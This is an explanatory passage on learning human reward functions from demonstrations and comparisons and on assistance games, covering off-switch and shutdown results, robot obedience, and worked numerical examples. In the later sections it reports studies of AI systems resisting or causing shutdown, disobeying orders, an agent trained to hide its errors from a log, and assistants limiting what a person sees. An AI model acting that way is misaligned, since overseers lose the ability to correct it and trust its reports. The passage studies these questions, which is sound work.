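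Once every signal has a probability, the system can multiply them:

P(all the signals | R) = P(first signal | R) × P(second signal | R) × …

Suppose a robot starts with a 50% probability that its owner cares about the rug. She walks around it, which she would do 60% of the time if she cared and 20% if she didn't. She then picks a recording in which the robot keeps off the rug, a choice she would make 90% of the time if she cared and 50% if she didn't. The walk alone would raise the robot's probability that she cares to 75%, and the choice alone would raise it to 64%. Together they raise it to 84%.

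Jeon and colleagues point out that a person also chooses which kind of signal to give. An owner who switches the robot off could have nudged it instead, so she probably thought a nudge wouldn't be enough.

Multiplying the signals' likelihoods is correct only if the signals are independent given the reward function. This means that if someone already knew what the teacher wanted, seeing one signal would not help them predict the next. The condition holds when the teacher makes independent accidental mistakes, but not when a false belief affects every signal.

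### A rough start, then finer comparisons

Jeon and colleagues tested combining demonstrations with comparisons on coloured grids of 25 by 25 squares, using simulated teachers who never made mistakes. The system could request ten demonstrations, ten comparisons or a mixture, and it chose the requests expected to rule out the most reward functions. Demonstrations ruled out many at first but very few later, while comparisons were slower but eventually ruled out more. The mixture narrowed the possibilities quickly at first and still reached the precision of comparisons.

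Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use this order in their DemPref method. The robot scores each movement by a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from an obstacle and its height above the table. It estimates the weights roughly from the teacher's demonstrations, then refines the estimate by asking the teacher to compare movements. In three simulated tasks, one demonstration and 10 comparisons did as well as 20 to 35 comparisons alone. A robot arm learned more slowly from three demonstrations than from one, which the researchers attribute to the task being hard to demonstrate well. A few bad demonstrations can make a robot give high probability to the wrong weights, and it then needs comparisons just to correct that error.

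They also asked 15 people to train a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations, and once with a single demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants judged that the arm did the task better after the mixed training, and they preferred that method. After some of the demonstration-only training, the arm made no attempt to reach the goal in testing, because it had learned to give too much weight to the block. Many participants had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard, which affected their demonstrations but not their ability to recognise a good movement. This is probably the best argument for collecting both demonstrations and comparisons. Participants didn't find the mixed method any easier, though, and the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison.

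Demonstrations can also give the teacher something worth judging. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games without showing them the score. The agents first imitated an expert, then improved by learning from comparisons of clips less than two seconds long. The combination beat pure imitation in most of the games. In Montezuma's Revenge, which takes a lot of exploring, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. An agent that moves at random hardly gets anywhere, so its clips are all much alike and it learns very little from the teacher's choices between them.

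In another game, Q\*bert, an agent trained with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons did better than one trained with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. But in Enduro, a racing game where the "expert" demonstrator played rather poorly, the demonstrations made the result worse. A program that knew the true score answered most of the comparisons, so these results measure how efficiently the agents learned a goal from a judge that was never wrong about it.

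### Fitting one reward function to both

The classic RLHF method for language models uses demonstrations and comparisons in separate stages. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, instead look for a single reward function that accounts for both. They maximise

w × (fit to the demonstrations) + (fit to the comparisons)

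where the first fit depends on how well a model trained on that reward function would predict the demonstrations. Training alternates between two steps. The first improves the language model according to the current reward function. The second adjusts the reward function so that demonstrations score higher than the model's own answers, and preferred answers score higher than rejected ones.

One of their examples shows how separate stages can go wrong. Two answers, A and B, are equally good. Of 100 demonstrations, 50 use A and 50 use B, while 10 comparisons happen to favour A by six to four. In the classic method, the language model learns from the demonstrations to give each answer half the time. The reward model, trained only on the ten comparisons, then raises A's share to 60%. The joint method combines the demonstrations and comparisons, so A's share is (50 + 6)/(100 + 10), or 51%.

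In an experiment that trained a small language model on 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, joint training reached an average score of 1.17, compared with 0.71 for standard RLHF. With 10,000 comparisons, the scores were 1.19 and 0.90. A larger model with 7 billion parameters, still small by 2026 standards, averaged 64.8% on six standard tests with joint training and 61.7% with the older approach.

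These gains are weaker evidence about people's preferences than they seem. Another reward model scored the first experiment, and the six tests cover subjects like school mathematics and common sense. The "demonstrations" in the first experiment were preferred answers from a dataset of comparisons, so they probably shared any mistakes the raters made. Joint training seems to make better use of the data, but the first experiment couldn't show whether one kind of evidence corrects the other.

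Pooling can make a shared mistake harder to correct. Suppose a teacher gives 100 demonstrations before learning an important fact, and 90 of them use A. She then learns the fact and answers ten comparisons, nine of which favour B. If every demonstration and answer counts equally, A's share is (90 + 1)/110, or 83%. The ten informed answers are better evidence of what she would want if she knew the facts, but equal counting gives them very little weight.

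### Choosing what to ask

If each answer costs the teacher some effort, the system should ask the questions that will teach it most. Bıyık and colleagues measure this by *information gain*:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | R)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the teacher's reward function were known. A question is therefore useful if the robot can't predict the answer but the teacher can easily give it.

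Suppose a car is choosing between two equally likely reward functions. It could ask whether the teacher would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. She can't tell these apart, so she answers at random and the information gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If it asks about 20 or 30 miles per hour instead, and she picks the speed she prefers 95% of the time, the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. A popular earlier method considered only how unpredictable the answer was, so it would give the highest score to a question comparing two identical recordings. In tests with people, the questions chosen by information gain were significantly easier to answer. The robot can also stop asking when the best remaining question would provide too little information to justify asking it.

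In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot ask about the features that the demonstrations neglected. As in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot first works out which features those are, but it then asks for comparisons instead of more demonstrations. It keeps what it learned about the features that the teacher handled carefully, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that features a language model judges irrelevant to the task have weights near zero. This leaves it unsure about the neglected features, so when it chooses questions by information gain, it asks about those.

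In simulations of two tasks, with one or two neglected features each time, this method did 13.0% better than the standard one after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest difference was 30.8%, after four questions. Much of the gain seems to come from discarding the misleading part of the demonstrations. A robot that multiplied everything together would have used its first questions to correct errors it could have left out.

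The robot can also tell the teacher which feature it is unsure about and ask her to concentrate on it. In a study with 12 people, discarding the misleading evidence and giving this explanation each improved what the robot learned, and combining them improved it more. The explanations made the questions easier, but people didn't clearly prefer having them. One participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the named feature compared with the others. The same problem appeared in the simulations. When only one feature had been neglected, explanations helped at first but later did harm, because answers about a single feature don't show how to weigh it against the others. The study also gave participants the objectives and told the robot which feature was neglected. At home, the robot would have to work out the neglected feature from the demonstrations, and if it got this wrong, it would discard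 good evidence.

### Three signals, one mistake

A robot bartender knows that a bottle holds petrol. Before the man does anything, the robot thinks there is a 99% chance that he wants gin and a 1% chance that he wants petrol. Independently of what he wants, it thinks there is a 10% chance that he believes the bottle holds gin and a 90% chance that he knows it holds petrol.

He reaches for the bottle, chooses it over a jug of water, and nods when the bartender picks it up. Suppose each of these signals has a probability of 95% if it fits his wishes and beliefs, and 5% if it doesn't. A bartender that assumes he knows what is in the bottle will now be 99% sure that he wants petrol. One that allows for a mistake has four possibilities to consider:

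| | Before | Probability of the three signals | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants gin, thinks it is gin | 9.9% | 0.857 | 91.6% |
| Wants gin, knows it is petrol | 89.1% | 0.0001 | 0.1% |
| Wants petrol, knows it is petrol | 0.9% | 0.857 | 8.3% |
| Wants petrol, thinks it is gin | 0.1% | 0.0001 | about 0% |

The second bartender thinks there is only an 8% chance that the man wants petrol, and more signals of this kind won't change that. Before any signals, the man was 11 times as likely to be a mistaken gin drinker as a well-informed petrol drinker. The signals fit both possibilities equally well, so the ratio is the same even after a hundred of them.

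It isn't enough for the bartender to know that people make mistakes. It must also allow for the *same* mistake to affect every signal. Suppose it assumed instead that the man had a fresh 10% chance of being mistaken each time. Each signal would then have a probability of 14% if he wanted gin and 86% if he wanted petrol, and the bartender would multiply these as if they were independent. These are the probabilities it would give to his wanting petrol:

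| Signals | Assumes he is informed | Allows a fresh mistake each time | Allows one lasting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 16% | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 78% | 28% | 8% |
| 3 | 99% | 70% | 8% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99% | 8% |

To tell whether the man wants petrol or has mistaken it for gin, the bartender can ask, "What's in that bottle?" The man's answer matches his belief 95% of the time. If he says "gin", the probability that he wants petrol falls from 8% to 0.5%. If he says "petrol", it rises to 63%. His answer is useful even though it may well be false, because the bartender already knows what is in the bottle and needs to find out what the man thinks is in it.

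A bartender that chooses questions by information gain would ask this one only if it allows for the man making a lasting mistake. It would then expect to learn about a quarter of a bit from his answer, and almost nothing from watching him reach again. A bartender that assumes the man is informed expects him to say "petrol" whatever he wants to drink, so it expects to learn nothing by asking.

Combining kinds of evidence helps when their errors have different causes. Here, a person's reach, choice and nod all depend on one belief, so if that belief is false, all three can mislead. With the robot arm, poor keyboard control spoiled the demonstrations but not the comparisons. If the participants had all been wrong about where the block was, though, both might have misled the robot in the same way.

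Evidence that doesn't depend on the mistake can be hard to find. A woman thinking of emigrating may read adverts for jobs in Lisbon, choose Lisbon over Oslo and approve a plan to move there, all because of the same mistaken idea of life in Lisbon. If the system asks her what she expects life there to be like, it can find mistakes only in the parts of her answer that it can check.

### Examples chosen to teach

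Evidence also means something different when the teacher chose it to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish a *literal* teacher, who does the task well, from a *pedagogic* one, who picks whatever will teach the system most.

In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. A literal teacher is equally likely to use either if the grass is allowed, and keeps to the pavement if it isn't. Suppose the robot initially thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, then sees the teacher on the pavement. If it takes her to be literal, it concludes that the grass is forbidden with probability 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%. If it takes her to be instructive, it is certain that the grass is forbidden, because an instructive teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, to show the robot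 that it was.

Both robots can be wrong about the teacher. With an instructive teacher, the literal robot learns less than it could. With a literal teacher, the other robot may become certain of something false. Milli and Dragan prove that the second error is never less harmful. If U is how well the pair does, with the teacher named first and the robot's assumption second, then

U(instructive, instructive) ≥ U(instructive, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, instructive)

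The first and last steps hold because each robot makes the best possible use of the kind of teacher it expects. The middle step holds because an instructive teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal teacher does.

They then tested both readings on data from 60 people who had moved around a grid with tiles of three colours, each either safe or penalised. Some people had only tried to score well, while others knew that a learner would watch them. In both groups, the literal reading worked at least as well as the instructive one for identifying the safe colours. The difference was not significant for the people who were trying to teach, but even a tie is surprising there, because the instructive model had been fitted to data of this kind.

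Part of the reason is that people vary. The instructive model fit better than the literal one for only 70% of the would-be teachers. But when Milli and Dragan simulated a mixture of both kinds of teacher, the instructive reading was still right 90% of the time, so something else about real teachers must have lowered its accuracy.

A more realistic model of teachers won't necessarily solve this. Milli and Dragan construct an example with two possible goals and nine demonstrations, three of which are ambiguous. Two of those three come from a teacher with the second goal. In one model, an ambiguous demonstration is equally likely under either goal. In another, it is twice as likely under the second. The first model predicts the demonstrations better, making all nine together four times as probable. But it gives the correct goals for all nine a lower probability, 12.5% compared with 14.8% for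 the second model.

Teaching also makes it less safe to multiply the likelihoods of the signals. DemPref assumes that a teacher ignores her earlier demonstrations when she gives another, but an instructive teacher would choose the next one to cover what the earlier ones left out. To do this well, she needs to know what the system has already learned, and she may be wrong about that.

*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) studies this with a card game. A teacher knows a rule, such as "red cards go in bin 1 and blue cards in bin 2", and teaches it to a program by placing cards one at a time. People tend to keep placing cards that look typical of the rule. If the red ones all happen to have ovals, the program can't tell whether the rule is about colour or shape, but the teacher may think she has made it obvious because she already has colour in mind.

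Their program estimates what the teacher thinks it has learned. When this estimate differs from what it has actually learned, the program states the rule she seems to be teaching and another that is still possible. In a study that analysed data from 30 people, each of whom taught three versions of the program, this version led them to choose significantly more informative cards. The teachers knew the rule and were mistaken only about what the program had learned, so a remark from the program could correct them. A teacher who was wrong about the rule would have needed a different kind of help.

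### When two explanations always coincide

Language models face the same difficulty as the program that saw only red ovals. The *Deep Value Benchmark*, which Ashkinaze and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether they attribute a user's choices to values or to style. A model first sees choices in which each value always appears with the same style. For example, the user always prefers an option that avoids harm in formal language to one that promotes justice in informal language. The test then swaps the styles, and the model must predict whether the user will prefer avoiding harm in informal language or promoting justice in formal language.

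Across nine models, the predictions followed the value only 30% of the time on average. No model reached 50%, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Newer models may behave differently.

The benchmark counts the value as the better explanation, but the user's choices fit both explanations. Perhaps this user does care more about formal language. The result shows that the models already favored the surface explanation before seeing the user's choices, which is worrying if people's choices usually have more to do with values than with style. More choices of the original kind wouldn't correct this preference, because the style and the value would still occur together.

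## How should a system act while the person's wishes remain uncertain?

A system often has to act before it knows what its teacher wants. The robot bartender still assigns an 8% probability to the man wanting petrol, but it has to pour something, ask a question or leave the glass empty.

### A shared aim that only the person knows

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, treats the problem as a game with two players who want the same thing. At each step, the person and the robot each choose an action, and both receive the reward

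R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the situation, a_H and a_R are the two actions, and θ describes what the person wants. She knows θ and the robot does not, although both know how likely each value of θ was beforehand. Researchers now call games of this kind *assistance games*.

The robot gets more reward if it learns θ, so it gains from watching the person, asking her questions and accepting correction. She gets more reward if θ is easy to infer. These incentives lead the robot to learn and the person to teach without anyone instructing them to. In the paperclip example, a person who considered only her own two items would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, giving up a little value on her own items to teach the robot.

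It might seem simpler for the robot to work out her reward function and adopt it as its own. But then it would want coffee whenever she did, as noted earlier, and it would also have a reason to avoid finding out that its current best guess was wrong. Paul Christiano gives an example in an essay on Arbital, a website about AI alignment. A robot is delivering a parcel and thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants it at home and a 40% chance that he wants it at the office. One route home passes the restaurant where he is eating lunch, and he will correct the robot if it is going to the wrong place. If the right place is worth 1 and the wrong place 0, each route is worth this much by the robot's own aim:

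| Robot's aim | Avoid the user | Pass the user |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver to his home (its best guess) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Deliver wherever he wants it | 0.6 | 1 |

The first robot would take a detour that lost it up to 0.4 in value to avoid the user, and the second would accept the same loss to meet him. Averaging the two guesses doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that values home at 0.6 and the office at 0.4 still expects more from avoiding him (0.6) than from meeting him (0.52). A robot in an assistance game has the same aim as the second robot.

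### When to let the person decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to a robot that a person can switch off. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that she makes the wrong decision at a rate e. Switching off is worth 0. The other two choices are worth

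acting alone = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

waiting = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

If she never errs, waiting is worth 6, because she stops every bad plan. Waiting is better than acting alone as long as her error rate, e, is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the plan is bad. When a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, a robot that would otherwise act should wait if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 95% sure of its plan should wait only if she errs less than 5% of the time. But if a bad plan would lose 100 instead of 10, the same robot should wait even for someone who errs 34% of the time.

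Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person always decides correctly, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either way. They also consider a person who makes Boltzmann choices. If the robot's belief about the plan's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

gain from waiting = σ² × (how steeply her approval rises with the plan's value) − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

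The first part is the benefit of learning from her decision. The second is the harm her interventions would do if they were random. A car driving a toddler to preschool is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler's decisions have little to do with how well it is driving, so the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

Making a robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this. In simulations, a robot that was less certain than its evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait, but it produced less value because it chose worse plans to propose. The loss was larger when it had more plans to choose from.

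A single error rate also hides the problem of false beliefs. A man who thinks a bottle of petrol is gin will approve the bad plan every time. If he approves good plans too, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, the same as acting alone. A veto protects people only from mistakes they can recognise, so the bartender should say what is in the bottle when it asks whether to pour.

### Should robots obey people who make mistakes?

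Suppose a person gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses all the orders so far to infer what she wants. If the second robot's model of her is right, it does at least as well on average, because her random mistakes tend to cancel out over many orders. It must sometimes disobey to do better. The more erratic she is, the more it can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

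This advantage can disappear if the model leaves out something she cares about. In simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot should obey at first and check whether each order, taken alone, fits its model. If orders often don't fit, the model probably lacks something, and the robot should go on obeying. In simulations with ten trial orders, this check improved the results when features were missing and did no harm when no features were missing. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err towards obedience for now.

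The earlier example shows how much a robot can lose by being overconfident. Suppose it is 99% sure that its plans will turn out well, but only 60% of them do. It won't wait for a decision from a person who errs 5% of the time, so it earns 2 on average instead of the 5.5 it would have earned by waiting.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a more extreme example, in which one robot in ten has a sign error in its code. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it always takes it. The 5% of cases that end in −50 lower the average by 2.5, which is more than the robot can gain even when everything goes well. Telling the faulty robot to shut down doesn't help, because it is certain that continuing is better. If the designers hard-wire it to obey the command,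 the person can get an average of 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, so that it still works when the robot's whole model of human preferences is wrong.

This seems right for shutdown, where obeying a mistaken command usually does little harm. It is less helpful for ordinary orders such as "pour me some of that". Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that uncertainty may not make an AI defer, either because it doesn't value learning or because it isn't certain to learn the person's actual preferences. The bartender has the second problem whenever the man's answer reflects a false belief.

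A robot can also fail to understand a correction. In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. The first shape needs a block at the side next. The second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot is 75% sure that she wants the second shape, but she wants the first, so she puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes she is building as though alone, she would do this for certain if she wanted the first shape and half the time if she wanted the second. Its belief in the first shape becomes

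0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%

The robot still assigns a higher probability to the second shape and completes it. She had no better move, because placing a block on top would have been even stronger evidence for the second shape.

A robot that expects her to be communicating can reason that if she had wanted the second shape, she would have put the block on top to make that clear. Since she put it at the side, the robot infers that she wants the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in one class of games, a single round of this reasoning is enough to find the best joint strategy. But Milli and Dragan found that real teachers were often easier to understand when taken literally, which is a reason for caution. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the communicative reading makes a robot more responsive to the person even when she isn't deliberately teaching. However, it would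 also make the robot more responsive to a block she had put down by accident.

### When each side sees only part of the situation

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each side information that the other lacks. A woman wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

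| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, the person should approve only when she has version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. They do better if the assistant asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking, since the worst result of running legacy code is −1. This raises the average to 1.75, so the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even when the person reasons perfectly.

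If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would approve only when the code matched her system. The assistant could then ask every time, and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues show that partial improvements, such as giving the person more information or letting the two exchange a limited message, can make the best assistant defer less often, even though the expected result never gets worse.

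Assistance games can remove one of the incentives to mislead that RLHF creates. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant installing a program that has a 50% chance of working. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the program works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, she should not run it, so she gets 0. With a log, she runs it only when the installation has succeeded, which is worth 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore does best by turning the log on. In Lang and colleagues' similar example, RLHF taught an agent to hide its errors by rewarding it for how the log looked.

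But even an assistant that shares the person's goals completely may have reasons to limit what she sees. Emmons and colleagues identify three:

- The assistant knows something she doesn't. If it knows which versions of a program will work on her computer but has no way to tell her, it can hide the others from her list.
- It wants to know something about her. If she is choosing between two similar machines, it can make one look like a different type to find out which type she prefers.
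- She makes mistakes. Suppose one of two commands is worth nothing and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. If she makes Boltzmann choices with β = 1, a full manual gives her 3.86 on average, while a summary that says only which command is better gives her 3.93.

The first two reasons disappear if the person and the assistant can communicate freely, although Emmons and colleagues point out that communication takes time and people and assistants may misunderstand each other. The third may reflect the Boltzmann formula more than how people behave. The formula does not include the manual's length, so the summary helps only because she chooses more carefully when she expects to gain 4 than when she knows she can gain only 1.

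Most of these examples are tiny because assistance games are hard to solve. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies a much larger one, a building task with about 10^400 possible goals. A standard reinforcement learning method produced assistants that barely helped. The paper instead adapts AlphaZero, a game-playing program that plans by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero needs to know the rewards, but the new version has to plan without seeing them or the goal behind the person's actions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated games in which the person's preference can change every round and the assistant sees only the person's actions. It gives learning algorithms for this setting and proves fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn in adaptive settings.

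### What if the person doesn't know either?

Stuart Armstrong objects that assistance games wrongly assume people know their true reward functions. He thinks people have partial models of the world with clear preferences inside each one, and that a "true" reward function would have to be constructed from these preferences. Suppose an AI asks a man what he really wants, and he says money and confirms that he is sure. An AI that assumes he knows his reward function has no reason to ask anything else, and tries to make as much money as possible. An AI that treats his answer as a simplification would ask how he would feel about having a fortune but nothing to spend it on, with everyone despising him.

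Despite this objection, the framework can still model a person who starts out not knowing θ and learns it from experience, as in the restaurant example based on Chan and colleagues' work. Chan and colleagues also tested a version in which the robot either chooses a slot machine itself or lets the person choose. The trained robot first tried the machines on the person's behalf, then let the person choose while it watched, and finally chose the machine it estimated to be best. It skipped the first stage if, in its model, the person already knew the payouts.

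The deferral calculation shows why that first stage can be worthwhile. Suppose the person faces ten plans like the one above but is at first wrong half the time. Waiting for her decision is then worth 6 − 5 = 1 per plan, while acting alone is worth 2, or 20 over the ten plans. But if the robot uses the first turn for a trial that is worth nothing in itself and reduces her error rate to 10%, waiting is worth 5 on each of the other nine plans, or 45 in total.

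People may also need help finding options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a game in which the person can't identify anything better than her current situation and relies on the assistant for recommendations. She can still tell it about her preferences through her choices.

None of this fully answers Armstrong. In Chan and colleagues' game, the payouts exist before anyone plays, and the person sees each one. If someone's preferences about emigrating form only as she thinks about it, there is no fixed θ for her and the system to discover. Somebody has to decide how to combine her partial preferences, and the system's questions may influence the result. The framework is therefore incomplete for someone working out what kind of life she wants, though it works for someone finding out which lunch she likes.

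### Learning less, or doing less

One response is to try to learn less. In what Rohin Shah calls *narrow value learning*, the system learns to produce the behaviour someone wants in a limited domain, without the expectation that this will carry over to unfamiliar situations. The domain can be as small as someone's taste in food, or much broader. Christiano describes narrow value learning slightly differently, as learning the subgoals and values that help a person reach their larger aims. *Ambitious value learning* instead looks for values that could be used to judge any situation, including those for which people have no standards yet.

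A system limited to a narrow domain doesn't have to settle what an ideal version of the person would want, and people usually know more about familiar things. If it learns from feedback, it can even do better than its teacher. But it has to detect when it has left its domain. A bartending system that has watched a man drink gin from his gin bottles on a hundred evenings has good evidence that he likes gin, but its experience doesn't cover the evening when one of the bottles holds petrol. A narrow system also offers little help with decisions like emigrating, where people may need help most.

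The system could also learn how the person wants it to behave. If someone asked the user in the delivery example whether the robot should avoid him so that he couldn't correct it, he would obviously say no. Christiano suggests that the robot could learn preferences like this the same way it learns where to take parcels. He admits this is more ad hoc than giving the robot a fixed aim of satisfying preferences it doesn't yet know, but it is easier to apply to systems with limited memory and computing power.

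This approach has an advantage when the teacher has false beliefs. The man is wrong about the bottle, but he can correctly say that he would want to know if a bottle didn't contain what he thought. A person can have well-informed preferences about honesty and correction without knowing the facts of the case. Such preferences could also rule out the tricks in Emmons and colleagues' examples, if the person minds being misled even when it benefits her.

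But preferences about behaviour don't tell the system which drink to pour, and a person can't give instructions about tricks that haven't occurred to her. These preferences may also conflict with the system's other goals. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. It is therefore harder than it sounds to build a system that works competently and leaves the button alone.

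A system could also help without inferring a reward function. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains assistants to increase the influence that a person's actions have on what happens. Such an assistant doesn't model what the person wants, so it can't be wrong about it. But its objective doesn't distinguish mistakes from deliberate choices, so it might help the man open the petrol.

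The last option is to choose cautiously among all the reward functions that fit the evidence. Suppose a woman is away and her gardening robot can't reach her. It thinks there is an 80% chance that she wants an old shrub gone and a 20% chance that she is fond of it:

| | Wants it gone | Is fond of it | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dig it up | 10 | −20 | 4 | −20 |
| Prune it | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
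| Leave it | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Poison the whole bed | −5 | −30 | −10 | −30 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once a robot can learn nothing more, the best policy on average is to maximise the average reward function, which here means digging up the shrub. A robot that compares worst cases would prune it instead, giving up 1.2 in average reward to avoid a possible loss of 20.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, describe two rules that need no probabilities, for people with several reward functions in mind. The first is the unanimity rule from the gin and tonic example. Here it rules out only the poison, because pruning is better whether or not she is fond of the shrub. The second rule keeps only options that are best under at least one reward function, so it also rules out pruning, the compromise a cautious gardener would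 probably choose. Both rules can leave several options, and the robot then needs another way to decide.

Comparing worst cases also has a problem, because adding 30 to everything in the "fond of it" column would give digging the best worst case without changing her choices. Comparing regrets, or how far each option could fall short of the best one, avoids this. Digging could fall short by as much as 24, leaving the shrub by 10 and pruning by 7, so pruning is still the cautious choice. The robot must still assume that the two columns use the same units.

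How well caution works also depends on which reward functions the robot considers. If they include one that is the opposite of everything she seems to want, no policy can guarantee that regret stays below half its largest possible value. Even the cautious choice may be one she hates if the robot leaves out the reward function that matches her actual wishes.

If the robot could phone her and get a reliable answer, the average would rise to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, so a call would be worth making if the trouble it caused took less than 4.8 off that average. If she had never thought about the shrub, a call might not settle anything. Pruning it would at least let her see the result when she got home and decide then.
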